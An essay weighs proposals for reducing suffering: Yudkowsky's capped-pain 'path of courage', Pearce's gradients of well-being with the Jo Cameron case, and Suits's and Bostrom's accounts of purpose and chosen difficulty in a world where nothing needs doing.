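The path of courage depends on telling bearable pain from crushing pain. A commenter on *Serious Stories* complained that either all pain is tolerable or all of it is intolerable, and told Yudkowsky to define his terms. His post suggests two definitions, one based on lasting damage and one on the balance of pain and pleasure. The argument with the Superhappies suggests a third, based on consent.

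Consider three people:

- A woman's husband leaves her after twelve years. She is wretched for a year and then recovers, though she trusts people a little less than before.
- A man has arthritis for thirty years. It never hurts more than moderately, but it hurts every day.
- A cellist auditions for orchestras for fifteen years, never wins a place, and gives up at forty.

**Lasting damage.** Yudkowsky wants to end the sort of pain that "grinds down and destroys a mind". As a rule, this could mean removing pain that leaves people permanently less able to think, work or care about others. The divorced woman's grief would stay, because she recovers. But in the week after her husband leaves, nobody knows that she will, so whoever applies the rule has to predict her recovery or watch her and be ready to step in. The cellist's disappointment would stay too, unless it made her too bitter to do anything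 else. (Her fifteen years are a loss, and no rule about pain gives them back.)

Under this rule, the man's arthritis should go if it wears him down until he stops seeing his friends, even though it is never intense. That seems right, and a rule based only on intensity would miss it. But if he is tough and stays cheerful, the rule allows his pain to continue for thirty years, although it does nothing for him. The other half of the path of courage, making minds harder to damage, worsens this problem because the rule then permits more pain. Someone could torture a perfectly resilient person for a week without breaking the rule. The rule should therefore also count overwhelming agony as bad enough to remove, even if it leaves no trace.

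A consent rule keeps pain only if the person accepts it, so the arthritis goes. The cellist auditioned knowing that most candidates fail, so she accepted the risk of disappointment. But accepting a risk is different from wanting the feeling that follows, and she might happily keep the auditions and take a pill for the disappointment.

The divorce shows that the answer can depend on when the woman is asked. On her wedding day, she might say she would want to grieve if the marriage ended. A week after her husband leaves, she might take anything that made the grief stop. Ten years later, she might be glad she felt it. If her wishes during the grief decide the matter, the rule lets people refuse any pain whenever it comes, which is close to Pearce's aim of ending all involuntary suffering. Yudkowsky wants to keep broken hearts, but few people would agree to keep theirs that week, so he would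 have to give more weight to what she says before or afterwards and explain why.

Yudkowsky also describes a world in which pain "does not overbalance pleasure". He doesn't specify whether to add up pain and pleasure over an episode, a life or the whole world, and the choice changes which pains may stay. Suppose a cellist gains 2 points a year from playing for fifteen years, then loses 5 points a year for three years after giving up. She ends up 15 points ahead, so her disappointment may stay, although the last three years alone would fail the test. The divorce likewise passes if the sum includes a happy marriage and fails if it starts on the day the husband leaves.

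If the man with arthritis has a good job and a loving family, his life also satisfies the rule. Someone could even satisfy it by giving him more holidays instead of treating his arthritis. Applied to the whole world, the rule would allow one person to be in agony as long as enough others were enjoying themselves.

The sum is also harder than it looks. Yudkowsky reports that losing fifty dollars or a coffee mug hurts 2 to 2.5 times as much as gaining it pleases, so equal numbers of gains and losses would leave a person worse off. He thinks the gap is far larger at the extremes, because no ordinary pleasure is as intense as the pain inflicted by the Inquisition's instruments. A world could easily have many more good days than bad ones and still fail the test.

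Of the three rules, the damage rule with the clause about agony comes closest to the purpose of the path of courage, because it covers pain that nobody should have to go through. The balance rule is at best a minimum standard. But only the consent rule would remove a resilient man's arthritis, and it is hard to defend a version of the path that leaves him in pain for thirty years for no benefit.

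### Capping pain at 7

Yudkowsky also worries that a limit on pain would not stay where people set it. On a scale from 0 to 10, the worst torture might be a 10 and a badly broken leg or a bitter divorce about a 7. If our generation removed everything above 7, our grandchildren would grow up without torture, cancer or slavery. They wouldn't think of these as evils that somebody had already abolished, and they would see a 7 as the worst thing that can happen to anyone. Yudkowsky asks whether they would then eliminate the pain of broken hearts too.

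If every generation removed the top 30% of the range it grew up with, as ours did, the cap would fall from 10 to 7, then to 4.9, 3.4, 2.4 and 1.7. After five generations, the worst experience would be something like a stubbed toe. The path of courage would lead to nearly the same place as Pearce's proposal, but more slowly, and several generations would still suffer pain like that of a broken leg.

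One explanation of why the grandchildren would keep lowering the cap is that people adapt, so a 7 would come to feel as bad to them as a 10 does to us. But if they adapted completely, our cap would have achieved nothing, and they would have no reason to lower it again because that would achieve nothing either.

The regress argument is stronger if we don't assume adaptation, so that a pain of 7 feels the same to the grandchildren as it does to us. If we removed pains of 8 because they hurt terribly, the grandchildren can point out that a 7 hurts nearly as much. They also can't justify stopping by appealing to the size of the change, as Yudkowsky suspects he is doing. Going from 7 to 0 is a smaller change for them than going from 10 to 0 would be for us, and the remaining change shrinks with each generation. A preference for small changes would therefore still take people to 0, in steps.

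The best reply is that damage doesn't depend on what people are used to. A thigh bone breaks under the same load whether or not its owner has ever heard of a heavier one. Similarly, if we set the limit at 7 because pain above that level leaves people unable to trust, sleep or work, the grandchildren can check whether pain at 7 does this to them. If they find that people with broken hearts recover, our reason for removing 8, 9 and 10 doesn't apply to 7, however dreadful it seems to someone who has known nothing worse.

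This reply stops the automatic slide, but the comparison with bone also points to a weakness in it. Bones that carry no load lose strength, as astronauts' bones do in orbit. If minds are similar, people who had never felt pain above 7 might break at 6, and the cap would have to come down after all. Whether moderate hardship makes people sturdier is a question for psychologists, but Yudkowsky's plan to strengthen people directly might solve the problem either way. No single cap would suit everyone, since the same divorce can ruin one person and not another. The cap would also have to account for duration, because a constant 3 over thirty years can do more harm than a 7 that lasts an afternoon.

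Even where the reply succeeds, it shows only that the grandchildren needn't remove 7 to protect people from damage, which isn't a reason to keep it. If they can safely remove a pain and the person who has it wants it gone, "it won't destroy you" is a poor argument for making that person endure it. Yudkowsky's own examples need separate defences. As with Brady's cases of bodily pain and remorse, a painless alarm could replace the pain of a burn, but perhaps not the guilt of having burned a friend. Heartbreak doesn't prevent any obvious injury, and anyone who wants to keep it has to explain what would be missing from a love that could end without it.

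## The view that all suffering can be replaced without losing anything of value

David Pearce argues that nothing of value would be lost without suffering, provided that something else served the functions pain serves now. He set out this view in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), a manifesto on his website HedWeb, and defended it again in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (2025), an interview with Ludwig Raal. He would change the biology of animals as well as people. He argues that political reform can't end suffering because people's moods drift back towards their usual level whatever happens to them, even after they win the lottery or get married.

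### Degrees of well-being

Pearce wants to replace pain with *gradients of well-being*, which are better and worse states that still guide action but are all pleasant. He is not arguing for permanent, uniform bliss like that of the rat at its lever, as many people assume, though he would let people live that way if they chose to. He told Raal that human feelings now range from about -10 to +10, where zero is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and that genetic engineering might move the range to between +70 and +100. He would use drugs only as a stopgap.

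The cellist who keeps auditioning for orchestras could live on such a scale. She would still prefer playing in an orchestra to teaching, so she would practise. After a failed audition her mood might drop from 90 to 75, and she would know from the drop that something had gone wrong. She would be disappointed, in that she had missed something she wanted and felt worse for it, but she wouldn't be suffering, because she would feel nothing unpleasant.

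One objection is that a cheerful cellist would overlook her mistakes. Pearce replies in *The Hedonistic Imperative* that people now take criticism as an attack, but might ask for more of it if they felt invincibly well. He also observes, however, that manic people find it hard to believe that anything is wrong. His proposal therefore depends on separating high mood from mania, and he points to people who have only the high mood.

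He makes a bolder claim about meaning, telling Raal that pleasure is its engine, because depression drains the meaning from life and intense pleasure makes things seem significant. This is good evidence about what makes life feel meaningful, but it doesn't show that a happier life is actually more meaningful, since a man in a manic episode may find deep significance in car number plates.

Pearce thinks the main obstacle to his project is a bias towards what people already have. He asks what we would say to an advanced alien civilisation whose members had never suffered, and he doubts that many people would urge them to introduce suffering. Yet in a poll that Katherine Power reports in *The End of Suffering* (2006), 72% of people said they wouldn't take a legal drug that made them happy, even if it had no side effects. If people reject a change from either starting point, bias is a natural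 explanation, but there are others. Asking the aliens to suffer means hurting somebody else, while refusing the drug affects only oneself. People may also suspect that a drug would make them happy without giving them anything to be happy about.

Pearce is also a negative utilitarian, who gives special priority to reducing suffering. He told Raal that he would press a hypothetical off-switch for all suffering, even though he would protect the sanctity of life in law. Few people would follow him that far, but his case for gradients doesn't depend on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom remarks in Power's article that someone who thinks some suffering is worth keeping can still agree that a huge amount of it is simply bad.

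### The same choices on a higher scale

Pearce's proposal has some mathematical support, because adding a constant to every utility leaves choices unchanged. Suppose a climber is an hour below a summit and clouds are building. If she goes on, she has a 60% chance of reaching the top and a 40% chance of getting frostbite in a storm. If she turns back, she will have a pleasant walk down. The middle column below adds 15 to each ordinary value. The last column multiplies each ordinary value by 1.5 and then adds 85, which produces Pearce's range.

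| | -10 to +10 | +5 to +25 | +70 to +100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit (60%) | +10 | +25 | +100 |
| Storm (40%) | -10 | +5 | +70 |
| Average for going on | +2 | +17 | +88 |
| Turning back | +3 | +18 | +89.5 |

She should turn back on every scale. Adding 15 to each outcome raises each average by 15, because the chances add up to 1, so turning back stays ahead by 1 point. Multiplying by 1.5 widens the gap but can't reverse it. Someone whose experiences range from +5 to +25 can therefore make the same decisions as someone whose experiences range from -10 to +10, even though the first person finds the storm mildly pleasant.

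But the result holds only if every outcome gains the 15 points, including death, and a dead person can't gain any. Suppose the climber has 1,000 days left at an average of 1 point a day, and a climb would give her 20 extra points with a 1% chance of killing her. Her expected loss is 10 points (1% of 1,000), so the climb is worth it. If each of her remaining days is 15 points better, she has 16,000 points to lose and her expected loss from the same risk is 160, so she should stay at home.

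So people on a higher scale would have reason to take fewer risks with their lives. Pearce might accept this, since he writes that very happy people have "a fierce will to survive". But he also writes that they take on daunting challenges against seemingly impossible odds, which fits the calculation less well if those challenges are dangerous.

### Reward, punishment and the hot stove

A bigger problem is that the calculation is about choices, while Pearce's proposal is about feelings. In decision theory, utilities only represent what someone would choose, and their zero point is arbitrary, like zero on the Celsius scale. Pearce needs a zero that isn't arbitrary, because he thinks experience is bad below it and good above it. In *If It Were Possible to Abolish Suffering, Should We Do It?* (2020), a debate with the psychologist Brock Bastian, he calls the scale of pleasure and pain, including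 its zero, "an objective feature of reality".

He may well be right, given the separate circuits for reward and punishment that Yudkowsky mentions. But if -1 and +1 are different kinds of feeling, the brain may use them for different things, so we can't assume that +5 will serve the same purpose as -10.

Bastian argues that a fall in pleasure won't replace pain, because it makes people less keen to approach a reward, whereas sudden pain makes them get away from a threat. Suppose a man whose mood is at +20 is listening to a song he loves when he rests his hand on a hot stove. If his mood falls to +12, he is still enjoying himself and may not look down until the song ends.

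A reader raised a different problem in a Hacker News discussion of the writer Gwern's essay *Pain Is the Only School-Teacher* (2020). If a burn only takes people from 1 to 0, they might seek it out to enjoy the return to 1. On the numbers alone this would be foolish, because a moment at 0 followed by a moment at 1 is worse than two moments at 1. It would be tempting only if relief brought extra pleasure, as it seems to for people who swim in icy lakes.

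Pearce answers such objections with examples and proposals from engineering. He points out that robots can already avoid damage, and presumably they feel nothing. He also suggests rerouting the nerves that carry injury signals to cells that produce less pleasure than their neighbours. Babies would then learn to protect themselves by seeking pleasure. This could work, because a signal can be sudden and hard to ignore wherever on the scale of pleasure and pain it ends. A fall from +100 to +70 in a tenth of a second might make the man pull his hand off the stove. But nobody has built such a system in a person, and Paul Brand's failure to make a painless alarm, which Brady cites, suggests that it would be harder than it sounds.

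Bostrom thinks that people could eventually abolish all suffering on Earth, but he told Power that people should wait until they have "the wisdom to do it right". He thinks a replacement for psychological pain would be much more complex than one for the pain of touching a hot stove, because sadness, jealousy and even hatred also have functions.

Bruce Charlton, an evolutionary psychiatrist whom Power also interviewed, argues that a society that made its people as happy as possible would lose to one that kept them a little less happy and more driven. Pearce replies that happy people are usually more assertive and harder to dominate. A society doesn't have to choose between happiness and drive if gradients of well-being can motivate people as strongly as pain does. If they can't, Charlton has a point, but it is about whether a painless society would survive, not whether life in it would be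 good.

### People who cannot feel bodily pain

Congenital analgesia (also called congenital insensitivity to pain), which Yudkowsky mentions, seriously harms people who have it. Small children with the condition may bite through their lips and tongues, burn themselves badly, or walk on a broken leg. Many people with it ruin their joints because they never limp or shift their weight to protect them, and an infection can become dangerous before anyone notices it. Adults have to learn explicit rules for avoiding injuries that other people learn to avoid through pain. They generally have ordinary emotions, including grief.

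Bastian is right that pain protects people. But people who can't feel pain have no other warning system in its place, so their injuries don't show that a different one would fail.

### Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a retired teacher in the Scottish Highlands, is a better example for Pearce because she seems to lack most mental pain as well. At 66 she had a thumb operation that is normally very painful, and she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol afterwards. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes what doctors found when they investigated further. The paper doesn't name her, but Medical Xpress' *Study reveals unique molecular machinery of woman who can't feel pain* (2023) does.

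Surgeons had replaced her hip the year before because of severe arthritis, which she said was painless. She had broken a wrist without pain, and she often noticed burns only when she smelled her own flesh burning. Even extremely hot Scotch bonnet chillies left only a pleasant glow in her mouth. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression and said that she hadn't panicked even in a recent car accident. She had many scars on her arms and hands, often forgot words mid-sentence, and lost track of her keys.

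She has a common variant of FAAH, the gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance that the body makes. The variant makes the enzyme less active. She is also missing about 8,000 letters of DNA from a neighbouring gene, which the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than the average of four other people. Her son has the deletion but not the variant, and he is partly insensitive to pain.

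To learn how the deletion works, Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues cut the same stretch of DNA from one of the two copies in human cells, and FAAH's activity fell by about half (*Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, 2023). They found that FAAH-OUT normally helps keep FAAH switched on, partly by preventing chemical tags from silencing it.

Ariel Levy, in a *New Yorker* profile excerpted in *A world without pain*, writes that Cameron has never experienced extreme rage, dread, grief, anxiety or fear. Her bad feelings stay bearable, like those in a Nora Ephron film. But she notices when others are upset or hurt. According to another extract, in NextDraft's *Pain and Buffering*, she immediately looks for a way to improve a bad situation and doesn't dwell on unhappiness.

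The blogger Scott Alexander goes further, writing in a passage reproduced in Scene Wiki's *Jo Cameron* that she can't feel any negative emotion and that, as far as anyone can tell, she is completely normal. Levy, who met Cameron, gives a more modest description that is easier to believe. If it is right, Cameron still has some unpleasant feelings, and her life looks more like Yudkowsky's path of courage with a very low cap on pain than like Pearce's world. Her case doesn't test Pearce's replacement for bodily pain either, because a burn doesn't cause a drop in pleasure that makes her move her hand. She has to smell the burn to notice it.

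Cameron has been married for decades, brought up two children and had a career as a teacher. Her case alone shows that a person can do these things and care about others without severe anxiety or dread, but it doesn't show what would usually happen to people with her biology. Doctors identified her because she lived to 66 and needed surgery, and they might never have noticed a child with the same genes who died of a painless infection. She has also lived among people who feel pain and who know, for example, when a hip needs replacing.

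It is also uncertain whether Cameron's genes explain her character. According to *The Woman without Pain* (2020), a blog post about Levy's profile, the scientists who study her wonder how much of her friendliness comes from her mutations. Alexander reports that a Twitter user searched the UK Biobank, a large database of volunteers' genes and health, and found a few other people with the same pattern of mutations, none of whom was unusually resistant to pain.

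That was an informal check on a handful of people, but researchers have had similar disappointments with other pain genes. *NaV1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 mutations linked to painful channelopathies* describes a search of the same database for 17 groups of mutations that earlier work had linked to pain disorders. The people who carried them had no more chronic pain than others. However, *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism* reviews a study of about 900 women having breast cancer surgery, in which those with two copies of Cameron's common variant were less sensitive to cold pain. So FAAH probably affects pain, but it may take more than her two mutations to produce someone like her.

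Nobody can yet reproduce her biology in anyone else. Companies have spent about twenty years developing drugs that block FAAH, but Mikaeili and colleagues note that none had reached clinical use by 2023. One drug caused a fatal brain reaction in a trial. Later research attributed the reaction to the drug's effects on targets other than FAAH.

### Whether happiness needs unhappiness

Pearce's world without suffering would be impossible if, as Orwell suspected, people could feel happiness only in contrast with unhappiness. Bastian (2018) defends a version of this claim against Pearce in *The Other Side of Happiness*. He asks how anyone who had only ever felt pleasure would know what it is, and points out that a hot pool feels best straight after a freezing one.

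Pearce's best reply is that nobody denies that people who have been depressed or in pain all their lives are really suffering, even though they have no happiness to compare it with. If misery needs no contrast, it is hard to see why happiness should. Bastian would need evidence that pleasure and pain differ in this respect, and the hot pool example shows only that contrast can increase a pleasure.

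Cameron is also evidence against the stronger forms of the claim. Habib and colleagues describe her as happy and optimistic, and she told Levy that pain is "an abstract thing" to her. She can evidently enjoy life without having felt agony or terror. Her case doesn't show that people need no bad feelings at all, because she probably has mild ones. But Pearce can accept that people need some contrast. He suggests that the contrast could be between pleasure and "superpleasure", and the 30 points between +70 and +100 are more than the whole range he thinks people have now.

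Bastian also cites an experiment in which Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman showed volunteers short films, some pleasant (ocean waves) and some unpleasant (corpses). Their overall verdict on each film depended mostly on its most intense moment and its end, and hardly at all on its length. Bastian concludes that lows matter as well as highs, because extremes make experiences memorable. But the most intense moment of a pleasant film is pleasant. A life between +70 and +100 would have peaks too, so the experiment gives no reason to think that people would miss unpleasant experiences.

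Bastian's strongest evidence comes from a study at Ohio State University. Researchers gave 167 students either 1,000 mg of paracetamol or a placebo and, an hour later, asked them to rate forty pictures from -5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive). Those who took paracetamol gave less extreme ratings to both the pleasant and the unpleasant pictures. They judged the amount of blue in the pictures just as the others did, so the drug hadn't simply made them less attentive. Bastian infers that people who reduce their pain are just as likely to reduce their pleasure.

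Pearce wants to add to every number in the climber's table, but paracetamol seems to have multiplied them all by something less than 1. A drug that turns -4 into -3 and +4 into +3 shrinks the scale without raising it. One painkiller doesn't show that every treatment must do this, but it does show that a treatment can reduce good feelings along with bad ones. Even Cameron may lack some good feelings. The title of a MetaFilter post about her, *71 Year Old Woman Cannot Feel Pain, Anxiety, or Exhilaration* (2019), includes exhilaration among the feelings she lacks. A headline is poor evidence, but anyone who wants to copy her biology should find out whether it is true.

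### Whether people would get used to it

Bastian's other main objection is that people adapt. A week at a luxury resort is delightful, but after a year the resort would bring little pleasure, and he expects the same of a life without pain. Pearce agrees about the resort, which is why he thinks better surroundings will never end suffering and wants to raise the level to which moods return.

The brain might undo the change, as it often does with a drug by becoming less sensitive to it. Pearce replies that evolution has no foresight, so it cannot anticipate the plan and block it, and that engineers could disable the mechanisms behind tolerance. This is a prediction, and people whose moods have been unusual for decades provide better evidence. Pearce says that twin studies show a strong genetic influence on people's usual mood, and he quotes his colleague Anders Sandberg, who claims to have "a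 ridiculously high hedonic set-point". At the other extreme, some depression lasts a lifetime. If adaptation always brought people back to the same middle level, neither condition would last. But nobody has ever been at +70, so these people show only that someone can stay high or low within the present human range.

Bastian suspects that even if moods stayed high, low levels of bliss might come to feel uncomfortable. Pearce answers that mood differs from income. A worker who gets a 25% rise may be unhappy if her colleagues get 50%, but a lasting improvement in her mood would remain an improvement whatever happened to theirs. This addresses comparisons between people, but not between her good days and her bad ones. Bastian also mentions badly wounded soldiers in the Second World War who reported no pain, apparently because a wound meant that they could go home. Their case shows that circumstances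 affect how much an injury hurts, but not that a pleasant feeling becomes unpleasant whenever a better one is available.

Pearce's wish to abolish adaptation conflicts with his reliance on gradients. He predicts in *The Hedonistic Imperative* that boredom will become impossible, and that every second of life could be as thrilling as watching the Creation. But gradients work only if some moments are better than others. Someone who enjoyed the first page of a novel as much on the fiftieth reading as on the first would have no reason to turn it. Pleasures must therefore fade a little when people repeat them. Pearce seems to accept this, since he says in his debate with Bastian that keeping well-being sensitive to information is vital. People in his world would then feel something that prompted them to move on, as boredom does, without being dreary.

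### Being happy while a friend suffers

One objection to replacing all suffering is that feelings, like beliefs, can fit the facts or fail to fit them. If a woman feels wonderful while visiting a seriously ill friend, then according to this objection her happiness misrepresents what has happened, and the friend might reasonably think that she hasn't understood the situation.

In the manifesto, Pearce considers a similar complaint, that nobody should be blissful in a universe that contains Auschwitz. He replies that happiness that harms nobody needs no more justification than the experience of redness. He adds that a duty to be sad about the past would never end, because people would also have to be sad about earlier sadness. His point about the past is sensible, but it doesn't apply to the woman's friend, who is ill now. The comparison with redness doesn't help him, because an experience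 of redness can be mistaken, as when a driver sees a green light as red.

He can give a better answer by appealing to gradients of well-being. If the woman's mood falls from +95 to +72 when she hears the diagnosis and rises again when the treatment works, it follows her friend's condition as closely as ordinary sorrow would, even though she never suffers.

A critic can reply that sorrow does more than track events. A person who feels sorrow experiences the illness as bad, whereas a person who feels only reduced pleasure experiences it as less good than health. The woman knows that the illness is bad and acts accordingly, but her feelings no longer agree with her judgement. Whether that matters depends on what people want from their friends. Mostly they want friends to notice, come and help, and Cameron seems to be good at this. But many people would also want a friend to be sad for them,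 and not just because sad friends are more attentive. If they are right to want this, Pearce's world would lack a real good that better engineering could not supply.

However, this loss is no reason to keep the friend in pain. Someone who is sad about her friend's suffering wants it to end, just as the generous man wants nobody to be hungry. If suffering ended everywhere, as Pearce intends, she would seldom have reason for this kind of sadness. The objection is strongest while only some people have changed, because a woman who can no longer suffer would then be visiting a friend who still does. It would also remain strong wherever people went on dying, since a death can be a terrible loss even if nobody suffers.

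## The view that chosen difficulty is enough, and whether its dangers must be real

A climber who could have taken a cable car or stayed at home has chosen the cold and effort of the climb. Some philosophers think that chosen difficulty like this could give a life everything that grief, poverty and disease are supposed to give it. If they are right, a good world could end every unwanted hardship, as long as people could still take on challenges such as climbing, chess or the cello. But people might find these activities pointless once nothing depends on them, and they might also feel that a climb only counts if somebody could die on it.

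### Games in a world where nothing needs doing

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave this view its clearest form in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a comic dialogue whose hero is the insect in Aesop's fable that plays all summer and starves in winter. Suits takes the insect's side. He starts by defining a game, although Ludwig Wittgenstein had used games as his main example of things that share no common feature. As Hurka and Tasioulas explain in *Games and the Good*, the definition has three parts:

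- **A goal** that someone could describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole or a person being on top of a mountain.
- **Rules** that forbid the most efficient way of reaching it. Golfers may not carry the ball to the hole, and climbers may not charter a helicopter.
- **An attitude**, which is that the players accept the rules because the rules make the activity possible.

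Suits defines playing a game, in short, as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A farmer who owns a harvesting machine but uses a scythe for fun is playing a game. His neighbour, who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine, is not, since he would use one if he had it.

Nothing in the definition mentions pain, danger or loss. The rule against helicopters doesn't forbid warm gloves, painkillers or an ambulance at the bottom.

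Suits then imagines a utopia in which people can order anything by telepathy. Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* describes how they tire of travelling and lounging on beaches and turn their ancestors' jobs into games. One man builds houses by carpentry because it takes more skill than ordering them, and others do scientific research for its own sake. Suits concludes that playing games is the supreme good, because people would still do it when they no longer needed to do anything.

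That claim is too strong. A cellist in this utopia could have a machine make the sounds, but she wants to play, and she isn't turning down a quicker way to do that. Talking to a friend doesn't involve an unnecessary obstacle either. Hurka (2019), who admires Suits, counts pleasure, understanding and love as goods alongside achievement. The view that chosen difficulty is enough can accept all of these, because it needs only the weaker claim that people with no problems to solve would still have difficult things worth doing.

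### The utopians' complaint

Suits wasn't sure that his utopia would last. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper imagines people in it deciding that "if their lives were merely games, then those lives were scarcely worth living". They persuade themselves, and then their neighbours, that houses made by people are more valuable than houses made by computers, and finally they ban the computers. Eventually everyone believes that carpentry and science are vital work and that games are pastimes again. The Grasshopper also has a recurring dream in which everyone alive is playing an elaborate game without knowing it, and anyone who becomes convinced of this ceases to exist.

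According to Research Outreach, the philosopher Vossen reads this as a choice between oblivion and delusion. She looks for a way out in the Grasshopper's suggestion that a utopia could rest on "really magnificent games". But a grander game wouldn't satisfy the utopians, because their complaint is that nobody needs the houses they build, not that carpentry is too small or too easy.

Mitchell thinks Suits's ending is about the present, and that the line between work and play is thinner than people suppose. This view has some merit. Hurka points out that there is no value in people drinking Coke rather than Pepsi, yet executives devote careers to it. Few of them conclude that their lives are scarcely worth living, though they might if they thought about it more. Suits's utopians miss being useful and are willing to lie to themselves to feel useful again, but they never ask for hunger or toothache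 back.

### What makes a difficult thing worth doing

Tying a shoelace isn't normally an achievement, but it is for someone with one arm (Bradford 2016, in *Featured Philosop-her*). Bradford and Hurka both infer from such cases that reaching a goal is an achievement only if it is difficult. Both also think that difficulty is itself a source of value, though they explain this differently.

Hurka thinks a difficult activity is good because it fits the world to a person's plans in a complicated way, and he offers a rough method of scoring this value. Each goal reached by competence rather than luck is worth 1 unit, plus 1 more for every other goal that served as a means to it. Suppose a climber needs two camps to reach a summit, and each camp requires two tasks, such as fixing a rope and carrying up food. The four tasks are worth 1 unit each, the two camps 3 each and the summit 7, for a total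 of 17. Seven unconnected successes would be worth only 7. A plan with more steps can go wrong in more places, so the more valuable climb is also harder.

These units are only illustrative, but they show the role of failure in Hurka's account. If bad luck stops the climber just below the summit, the summit no longer counts and her total falls to 10. The value belongs to the complicated plan rather than to the possibility of failure that comes with it, and actual failure only takes value away.

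Hurka adds that it is good to love a difficult activity for its difficulty. He tells a story about Pete Rose, a baseball player whom many disliked for how far he would go to win. Late in a famous game of the 1975 World Series, Rose told an opposing coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played. His team lost, and afterwards he said much the same to his manager. Someone can evidently care a great deal about winning without being crushed by losing.

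Bradford thinks difficulty is good because it exercises the will, which she regards as one of the characteristic human capacities, like reason. On her account, an achievement is a difficult and competent process that ends in some product. The product can be worthless, as being on top of Everest is. Success can also depend on luck, as the development of penicillin did, provided the people involved were competent. Oddly, this account implies that washing clothes by hand in a basin would be a valuable achievement. Bradford accepts this, though she thinks most people have more valuable things to do. She points out that people bake bread and brew beer even when better bread and beer are easy to get.

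If difficulty means effort, a man who plays football badly in the park but tries as hard as Lionel Messi does something just as difficult. Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, finds this implausible. He proposes that one kind of difficulty is a low probability of success for some broad group, such as adults in general. On this account, Messi's goals are difficult even when he scores them easily, and so is the violinist Jascha Heifetz's effortless performance of Paganini's caprices. Bradford's view implies that the performance was no achievement for Heifetz. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) also argues that the effort view gets some central cases wrong, because it considers only the will and ignores other human capacities that an achievement can express.

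Neither account requires that the person who achieves something was likely to fail. On von Kriegstein's, the caprices are difficult because most people would fail at them, even though Heifetz was almost certain to get them right. On Bradford's, a fit woman who walks across a continent makes an enormous effort even if nobody doubts that she will finish. Failure is one of the mildest hardships that people say a good life needs, and the value of achievement seems to depend on it less than one would expect. The value of playing games may depend on it even less if Tasioulas is right, in his half of *Games and the Good*, that the main good in playing a game is play rather than achievement.

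Chosen difficulty does have one shortcoming, which bothers Suits's utopians. Hurka borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who devotes his life to preserving Venice. If his efforts save the city, his work was better than if Venice had sunk, because he achieved something good in itself. Getting a ball into a hole isn't good in itself, so Hurka thinks people should admire Tiger Woods and the chess champion Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela. In Suits's utopia, a man could perform every procedure doctors now use, but if pressing a button would cure the patient anyway, he hasn't cured anyone who would otherwise have stayed ill.

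Hurka concludes that a perfect world would lack an important good, but he thinks it might still be better on balance than any world where people could have that good. No decent doctor would refuse to press a button that cured all her patients. If she kept them ill so that her skill would still matter, she would be like a man who keeps people hungry so that he can feed them. Danaher, writing for the IEET, uses Suits and Hurka to argue that a life of games would allow a non-traditional kind of flourishing and might be a plausible model for life after work.

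### Purposes that come from other people

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks whether anything could give people a purpose in a *solved world*, where technology can do everything useful and human effort isn't needed, a condition he calls "post-instrumental". Machines would do people's jobs, and even exercise and study would be a waste of time, because tiny robots could keep people's bodies fit while they slept and a computer could put new knowledge straight into their brains.

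In *The path to utopia* (2024), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Bostrom compares the things people have to do, like earning the rent and brushing their teeth, to the hard outer shell that gives an insect its shape. He wonders whether people without such a shell would become "contented pleasure blobs", and he has two main answers.

His first is *artificial purpose*, adopting a goal in order to have something to strive for. His example is golf, and like Suits he notes that the restrictions have to be part of the goal. A golfer who asked an AI to put the ball in the hole wouldn't have done what she set out to do. He thinks a life of games, beauty and intense pleasure already looks much better than lying on a mattress in drugged bliss.

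Bostrom's second answer comes closer to what the utopians want. If someone wants to please another person, and that person wants them to do something without help, they have a real reason to do it, and no machine can do it for them. A grandfather might want his granddaughter to play the cello at his birthday party, even though a machine would play better. If she cares about him, she has a reason to practise that she didn't invent. Bostrom thinks traditions work the same way, because people wouldn't be keeping up a ritual if they had robots perform it. His interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, gives the example of a wedding guest who has an AI write their speech. The speech might be excellent and the guest might still let the couple down.

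Scott Alexander describes a more elaborate version in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Person A pledges to be sad unless person B climbs Everest, and if A can't be sad naturally, technology can ensure it. B then has to climb to save A from misery, and A has the satisfaction of giving B a purpose. Alexander finds this "a little gimmicky" and suggests that a more natural case is playing in a competition that matters to one's community, like the World Cup.

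The pledge is worse than a gimmick because it brings suffering back as a threat. A will be miserable if B gives up at the second camp, and A made the pledge only to give B something to do. B could also solve the problem by asking A to drop the pledge. The grandfather's wish has neither fault. He didn't adopt it to keep his granddaughter busy, and if she played badly he would probably be a little disappointed and soon get over it. This suggests that purposes that depend on another person's wishes work best when nobody has designed them to serve as purposes.

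Wishes like the grandfather's are common, and people wouldn't lose them by becoming rich or healthy. It is harder to say whether they could fill a life. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* observes that most of the purposes in Bostrom's book depend on social ties. The reviewer thinks Bostrom overlooks a better answer, and briefly mentions that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias, doubts that people in such a future would share Bostrom's values. He says futurists tend to imagine cultures with values close to their own, although such values barely existed even a few centuries ago. He also notes that Bostrom says little about honour or having countless descendants. If Hanson is right, people who had always lived in a solved world might not feel the utopians' complaint, although that wouldn't show it was mistaken.

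Bostrom suggests in *Deep Utopia* (2024) that even if life in a solved world had less meaning, wonderful experiences might make up for it. In his review of the book, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton replies that this requires an account of how much each source of value counts, and Bostrom doesn't supply one.

That is a fair criticism of the comparison between a rich life and a meaningful one, but the actual choice also involves getting rid of the bad things in human and animal life. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that this might be reason enough to want such a world. A woman whose son has leukaemia can want a cure without a theory of how pleasure compares with meaning.

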